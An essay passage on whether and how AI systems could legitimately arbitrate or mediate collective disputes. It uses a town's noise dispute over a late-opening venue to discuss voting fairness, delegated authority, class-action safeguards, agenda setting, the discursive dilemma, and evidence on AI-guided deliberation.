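Peter Singer's argument for accepting the result of a fair vote doesn't depend on consent. The residents of the street have to live with one closing time but disagree about what it should be, and nobody's opinion counts for more than anyone else's. If the light sleeper insists on her own plan after losing a fair vote, she is in effect claiming the right to decide for everyone. An equal vote is a compromise in which each person gives up that claim as long as the others do too.

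The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* recounts Estlund's objection that a coin toss also treats everyone equally. If fairness were enough, the town could toss a coin instead of deliberating. Most people would find that a poor way to settle a serious dispute, which suggests that a procedure must also tend to produce good decisions.

Repeated votes can also leave the same minority losing each time. If light sleepers make up 40% of the town, they may lose on the venue, then on a beer garden, then on early-morning deliveries. Each vote is fair on its own, yet they get nothing in return for accepting the results. A proportional veto would help, but residents who disagree about the closing time may also disagree about whether to adopt the veto, and a vote on that needs its own voting rule.

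Fairness is also harder to see when an AI makes the decision. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the rules must be evident to everyone, and that everyone must know that they are. A public count of paper ballots meets this condition, but a model that privately interviews a million people and announces a result does not, even if it weighs them all equally. If an AI only drafts proposals for an ordinary vote, the vote itself remains as visible as before.

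### Better decisions

According to Joseph Raz, an arbitrator has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by using their own judgement. The residents already have reason to let one another sleep and to share the cost of soundproofing fairly. An arbitrator might set one figure for each household's contribution, which 1,000 households could not easily do by each working out what seems fair. It can have authority even if some of its orders are wrong, as long as obeying orders of that kind works better overall, though Raz allows exceptions for clear mistakes.

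This kind of authority doesn't apply equally to everyone. An acoustic engineer who understands the building better than the arbitrator has less reason to defer about the bass than her neighbours do. The argument also gives the arbitrator authority regardless of what most residents think, which seems disrespectful to adults who have considered the matter carefully.

This argument will become more tempting as AI becomes more capable. Revel and Pénigaud worry that if people regarded a system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to challenge it and deference to it would become unconditional. Condorcet's jury theorem raises a similar worry about majorities. If 10,000 voters each have an independent 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Outvoted residents would then have to accept both that they must comply and that they are probably wrong.

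The theorem assumes there is a correct answer. An arbitrator can build a record of accurate predictions about noise levels, because people can measure the noise afterwards. But no measurement can show whether the town was right to give up some residents' quiet so that others could have concerts, so the argument from good outcomes works best for the factual parts of the dispute.

### Authorisation by an elected body

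The fourth argument derives the arbitrator's authority from an existing institution. The town council, which residents elect with equal votes, may make rules for the whole town and delegate decisions to a body it supervises. If the council can overturn the arbitrator's orders, and voters can replace the council, the orders carry the council's authority. This arrangement covers people who never consented and provides a way to correct mistakes, so it seems the most practical basis for collective arbitration.

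Its weak point is supervision, because nobody answers for the result if councillors say that the AI decided and its developer says that the council chose to use it. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a language model can't answer for it either, because it has no moral responsibility and can produce plausible reasons for whatever it is asked to justify. They reject binding uses altogether and would use such systems only to help people discover what they think. A milder response is to have an official approve each order and defend it in public, much as a human arbitrator signs the AI's draft under the American Arbitration Association's rules. This works only if the official has the time and knowledge to disagree with the draft.

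### How courts bind people who never appeared

Courts already bind large numbers of people who took no part in a case. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. A judge must first find that the claims have enough in common and that the representatives will protect the whole group. If the case is mainly about money, the members receive notice and can opt out to keep their right to sue separately. A judgment or settlement binds those who do nothing. Members can object to a settlement, and the judge can approve it only after holding a hearing and finding it fair, reasonable and adequate.

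These safeguards partly replace consent. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a court to bind absent class members with money claims if they had notice, a chance to take part or opt out, and adequate representation. But Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller found in 2004 that, on average, fewer than 1% of members opted out. Some who stayed may have been satisfied and others may never have read the notice, so their silence is as hard to interpret as that of people who rarely revise what their AI delegates write.

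Opting out also makes little sense for a closing time, because the music reaches the people who opt out too. Under American law, when a class seeks a single order that covers all its members, such as an injunction against a factory, the court can bind them without letting them opt out. A town could similarly make the closing time binding on everyone while letting residents refuse the standard compensation and claim their own losses individually.

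The requirement of adequate representation would matter most in the venue case. In *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), white landowners in Chicago tried to enforce an agreement that barred Black people from living in the area. A court had upheld the agreement in an earlier case, supposedly brought on behalf of all the landowners. The Supreme Court held that people who wanted to enforce the agreement could not represent those who wanted to resist it. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Court rejected an asbestos settlement partly because people who were already ill wanted generous payments now, while those who might fall ill later needed the money to last. By the same reasoning, residents who want cash could not represent light sleepers, and current tenants might not represent future ones, who would benefit more from soundproofing.

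Many consumer and employment contracts ban class actions and require individual arbitration, so lawyers began filing thousands of individual claims at once, a practice called mass arbitration. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant paying about $9.5 million in fees. Some arbitration providers try to save money by deciding a few test cases and applying the results to the rest. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement between a ticket seller and its customers that used this method. Among other problems, the test cases could bind customers who had received no notice of them, had no chance to be heard and could not opt out.

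Cheap AI arbitration could reduce the need for test cases, because an arbitrator could hear from each of 5,000 residents about the noise in their bedroom and set compensation individually.

### Who counts as a party

Suppose 200 people live close enough to hear the venue, and 150 of them oppose late opening. Of the other 9,800 people in the town, 5,500 support it. Late opening loses 75% to 25% among those who can hear the music, but wins 55.5% to 44.5% across the whole town. Whoever draws the boundary therefore decides the result, and the residents can't settle the boundary by voting without first deciding who may vote on it.

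A common answer is that everyone affected should have a say, which would include bar staff and musicians who live elsewhere and people who haven't moved in yet. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in large digital processes because they can include more of the people who would otherwise bear the burdens of a decision without a say in it. But almost everyone in the region is affected slightly, so a million people who might attend one concert could outvote the 200 who hear all of them. It would be more reasonable to let the wider public advise on whether the town needs nightlife and give those within earshot a separate vote or veto over the conditions. An elected council or a court would have to draw that line and let people appeal against it.

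### Who words the question

People may answer "Should the venue be allowed to open late?" differently from "Should residents have to put up with music after 11 pm?", and neither question mentions the option of soundproofing. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, objects that this lets the AI system define the political agenda. Control over the agenda would matter far more in a binding process than it does in an experiment.

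Human organisers have the same power. Petit and Oleart (2026) argue that citizens' panels in the European Union align participants' contributions "by design" with dominant economic and political interests. Revel and Pénigaud observe that citizens' assemblies tend to get their questions from sponsors, and suggest that open-ended answers could reveal when people reject the framing. An AI mediator could therefore begin by asking residents what the dispute is about. If half of them talk about taxis honking at closing time, a vote on soundproofing would leave out much of the problem.

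### Which rights are not open to a vote

One democratic argument for limiting majority decisions is that if an equal vote is valuable because it treats people as equals, a majority may not use it to abolish some people's votes. On the same view, basic civil rights also limit what a majority may decide.

Before voting begins, the town could rule out any proposal that seriously endangers someone's health, and the arbitrator would choose only among the rest. This would protect the resident whom the noise makes ill, no matter how few others it makes ill or how much other people would gain.

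But somebody has to decide how much noise violates the right. If any disturbed sleep counts, every resident regains a veto, and if only permanent injury counts, the protection may come too late. The owner can also claim a right to run a business. An AI could estimate the health risk at different noise levels, but a legislature should set the acceptable risk and an independent court should hear appeals.

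### Who controls the mediator

A venue owner who pays for the AI mediator could choose a model that favours businesses, or change its instructions after seeing early results. A town council could do the same if it wanted the venue's taxes. The developer also has influence, even without meaning to, because it chooses the training data and what the system optimises. Palomo Hernández suspects that Google benefits from showing a socially useful side of AI because this may reduce demands for regulation. This claim about motives doesn't show that the system is biased, but a town would have reason to be careful if the dispute were with Google.

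Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such a system. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation. A small town council probably could not inspect a language model on its own.

The town could still take some simple precautions. It could let the owner and the residents choose the model together, publish the instructions, and forbid changes once the process started. An independent auditor could rerun the case with a different developer's model. If the recommended closing time changed, the residents would know that the choice of model had mattered. If it stayed the same, that would be only limited evidence that the recommendation was sound, since different models often share errors.

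### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

An arbitrator usually has to give reasons, which creates a problem that a vote on a closing time doesn't have. Suppose the owner is liable for damages only if there was a nuisance and they caused it. Three equally large groups of residents judge the case.

| Group | Was there a nuisance? | Did the owner cause it? | Is the owner liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
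| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No, the bar next door did | No |
| Third | No, the noise was normal for a city | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views are consistent, but the majority positions contradict each other because two-thirds accept each premise and two-thirds reject the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's 1986 work on courts brought the problem to wider attention, though versions of it go back to at least 1922.

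An AI arbitrator that follows the majority on the premises will find the owner liable even though two-thirds of the residents reject that verdict. If it follows the majority on the conclusion, it can't use the majority's views on the premises to explain the verdict. A language model could write a persuasive opinion either way, so the town should decide which majority counts before anyone knows the results.

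A larger group doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each resident has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, independently of everything else. Only about 36% will then accept both. With a million residents, majorities will almost certainly accept each premise and reject the conclusion.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure avoids this kind of paradox while meeting certain natural conditions, as *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) recounts. Their theorem resembles Arrow's, but concerns judgements of true and false instead of rankings. For two premises and a conclusion that holds only if both are true, a procedure can't meet all of these conditions:

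- It accepts any combination of judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- It treats all people alike.
- It decides each question only from people's answers to that question, and by the same rule for every question.
- It answers every question without contradicting itself.

In the table, "there was a nuisance", "the owner caused it" and "the owner is not liable" each have two-thirds support, so a procedure that treats all people and questions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and rejecting them means holding the owner liable while finding that there was no nuisance and that the owner didn't cause one.

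The town therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could let people vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from them. This provides reasons for the verdict and can also be more accurate. If the owner did cause a nuisance and each resident has an independent 60% chance of judging each premise correctly, a majority vote in a large town will get both premises right, while a vote on liability will get the verdict wrong. But residents can manipulate the procedure. If the second group falsely denies that there was a nuisance, that premise fails and the owner escapes liability, which is the verdict they wanted.

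Voting only on liability removes this temptation, but the arbitrator could then report only how many people held the owner liable. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) describes a more general rule that also does not decide each question separately.

Another option is to leave some questions unanswered. If a statement needs support from more than two-thirds of the residents to pass, the three conflicting statements can't all pass. Each resident can consistently accept at most two of them, so average support for the three can't exceed two-thirds. In the example, though, none of the three would pass, so the case would remain undecided.

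Discussion might also remove the conflict. If a recording convinces the second group that the noise came from the venue, the majorities on all three questions will be consistent. Finally, the town could give up treating everyone alike and let an acoustic engineer decide who caused the noise, while residents judge whether it was unreasonable. This seems the best solution for a dispute like this one, because expertise matters far more for the question of cause than for the question of reasonableness.

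### Whether seeking endorsement replaces deliberation

Several critics think a system like the Habermas Machine is wrong to aim for the statement with the most endorsement. Palomo Hernández argues that it overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, Volpe raises doubts about what kind of agreement such a system generates and whether it is morally inclusive. Zaghouani reports Alvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that such technological fixes replace political agency with optimised text. A related objection is that Habermas saw consensus as something people presuppose when they give one another reasons, not as a target for deliberation.

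Revel and Pénigaud similarly think that adding up statements can't replace deliberation, in which people have to justify themselves to others and may change their attitudes. In the venue case, the owner might endorse a sentence about respecting residents' sleep without hearing what three months of broken sleep did to a particular neighbour. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that the Habermas Machine experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more.

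Tessler and colleagues accept that some of this may be lost without direct contact, but reply that people may speak more honestly in private and that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also say that the system isn't meant to produce binding policies on its own. Revel and Pénigaud add that face-to-face assemblies can produce agreement through conformity.

These replies work for a mediator whose statements people can discuss and reject, but they are much weaker for an arbitrator. If the most widely endorsed statement became a binding order, a resident who had endorsed it only as a fair summary of the disagreement would have helped make a law without intending to. A town should therefore ask separately whether a text describes the dispute fairly and whether it should bind people.

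Zaghouani's proposal would also change what the system optimises. It scores each draft as

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it leaves out important criticisms. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree in advance on acceptable ranges for the four weights. Each draft would also have to state an unresolved conflict, and people would have to ratify the result and could veto it. The formula is untested, and the choice of weights would affect the outcome just as the choice of a welfare function does, but the residents could at least see and debate that choice.

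### Helping people reason before they talk

An AI can also support deliberation without writing proposals. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports an experiment from October 2026 with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies in a text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

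Before the discussion, everyone read a short neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not to press them to change their minds. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

A language model then scored the messages on seven aspects of quality, including how well people justified their views and how they treated counterarguments. Groups prepared by the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62% of them scored above the median control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing, while written reflection alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members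 disagreed at the start, where AI-prepared groups scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the control groups. Groups without opposing views scored about the same in all three conditions.

Written reflection even had some drawbacks. People who reflected in writing rated their understanding of the policy lower, which may have been healthy modesty, but also took slightly more extreme positions than the control group. People who talked to the AI reported slightly more empathy for opponents than the writing group, and a better understanding of opponents' reasons than either other group. Most of these differences faded after the discussion, perhaps because talking to real opponents had similar benefits.

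The AI seems to have led people to reconsider earlier, without changing their opinions more than they would otherwise have changed. During the reflection stage, 30% of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% after written reflection and 17% after the video. But by the end of the discussion, the average change in opinion was about the same in all three conditions.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can support people's own reasoning in a group, but the effect was modest. The same model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to arguments people had picked up from it, although checks against another model and human ratings of 108 messages supported the scores. Everyone in a group had also prepared in the same way, whereas in a real town only some people would.

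The civic organisation DemocracyNext proposes a stricter test in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate*. Its central question is whether AI leaves participants more capable at the end of a process than at the start. The experiment lasted about half an hour, so it can't show whether people would argue better in their next dispute without the AI's help. The participants also didn't have to live with a decision, so it doesn't show whether better discussion would have made the losing side more willing to accept one.
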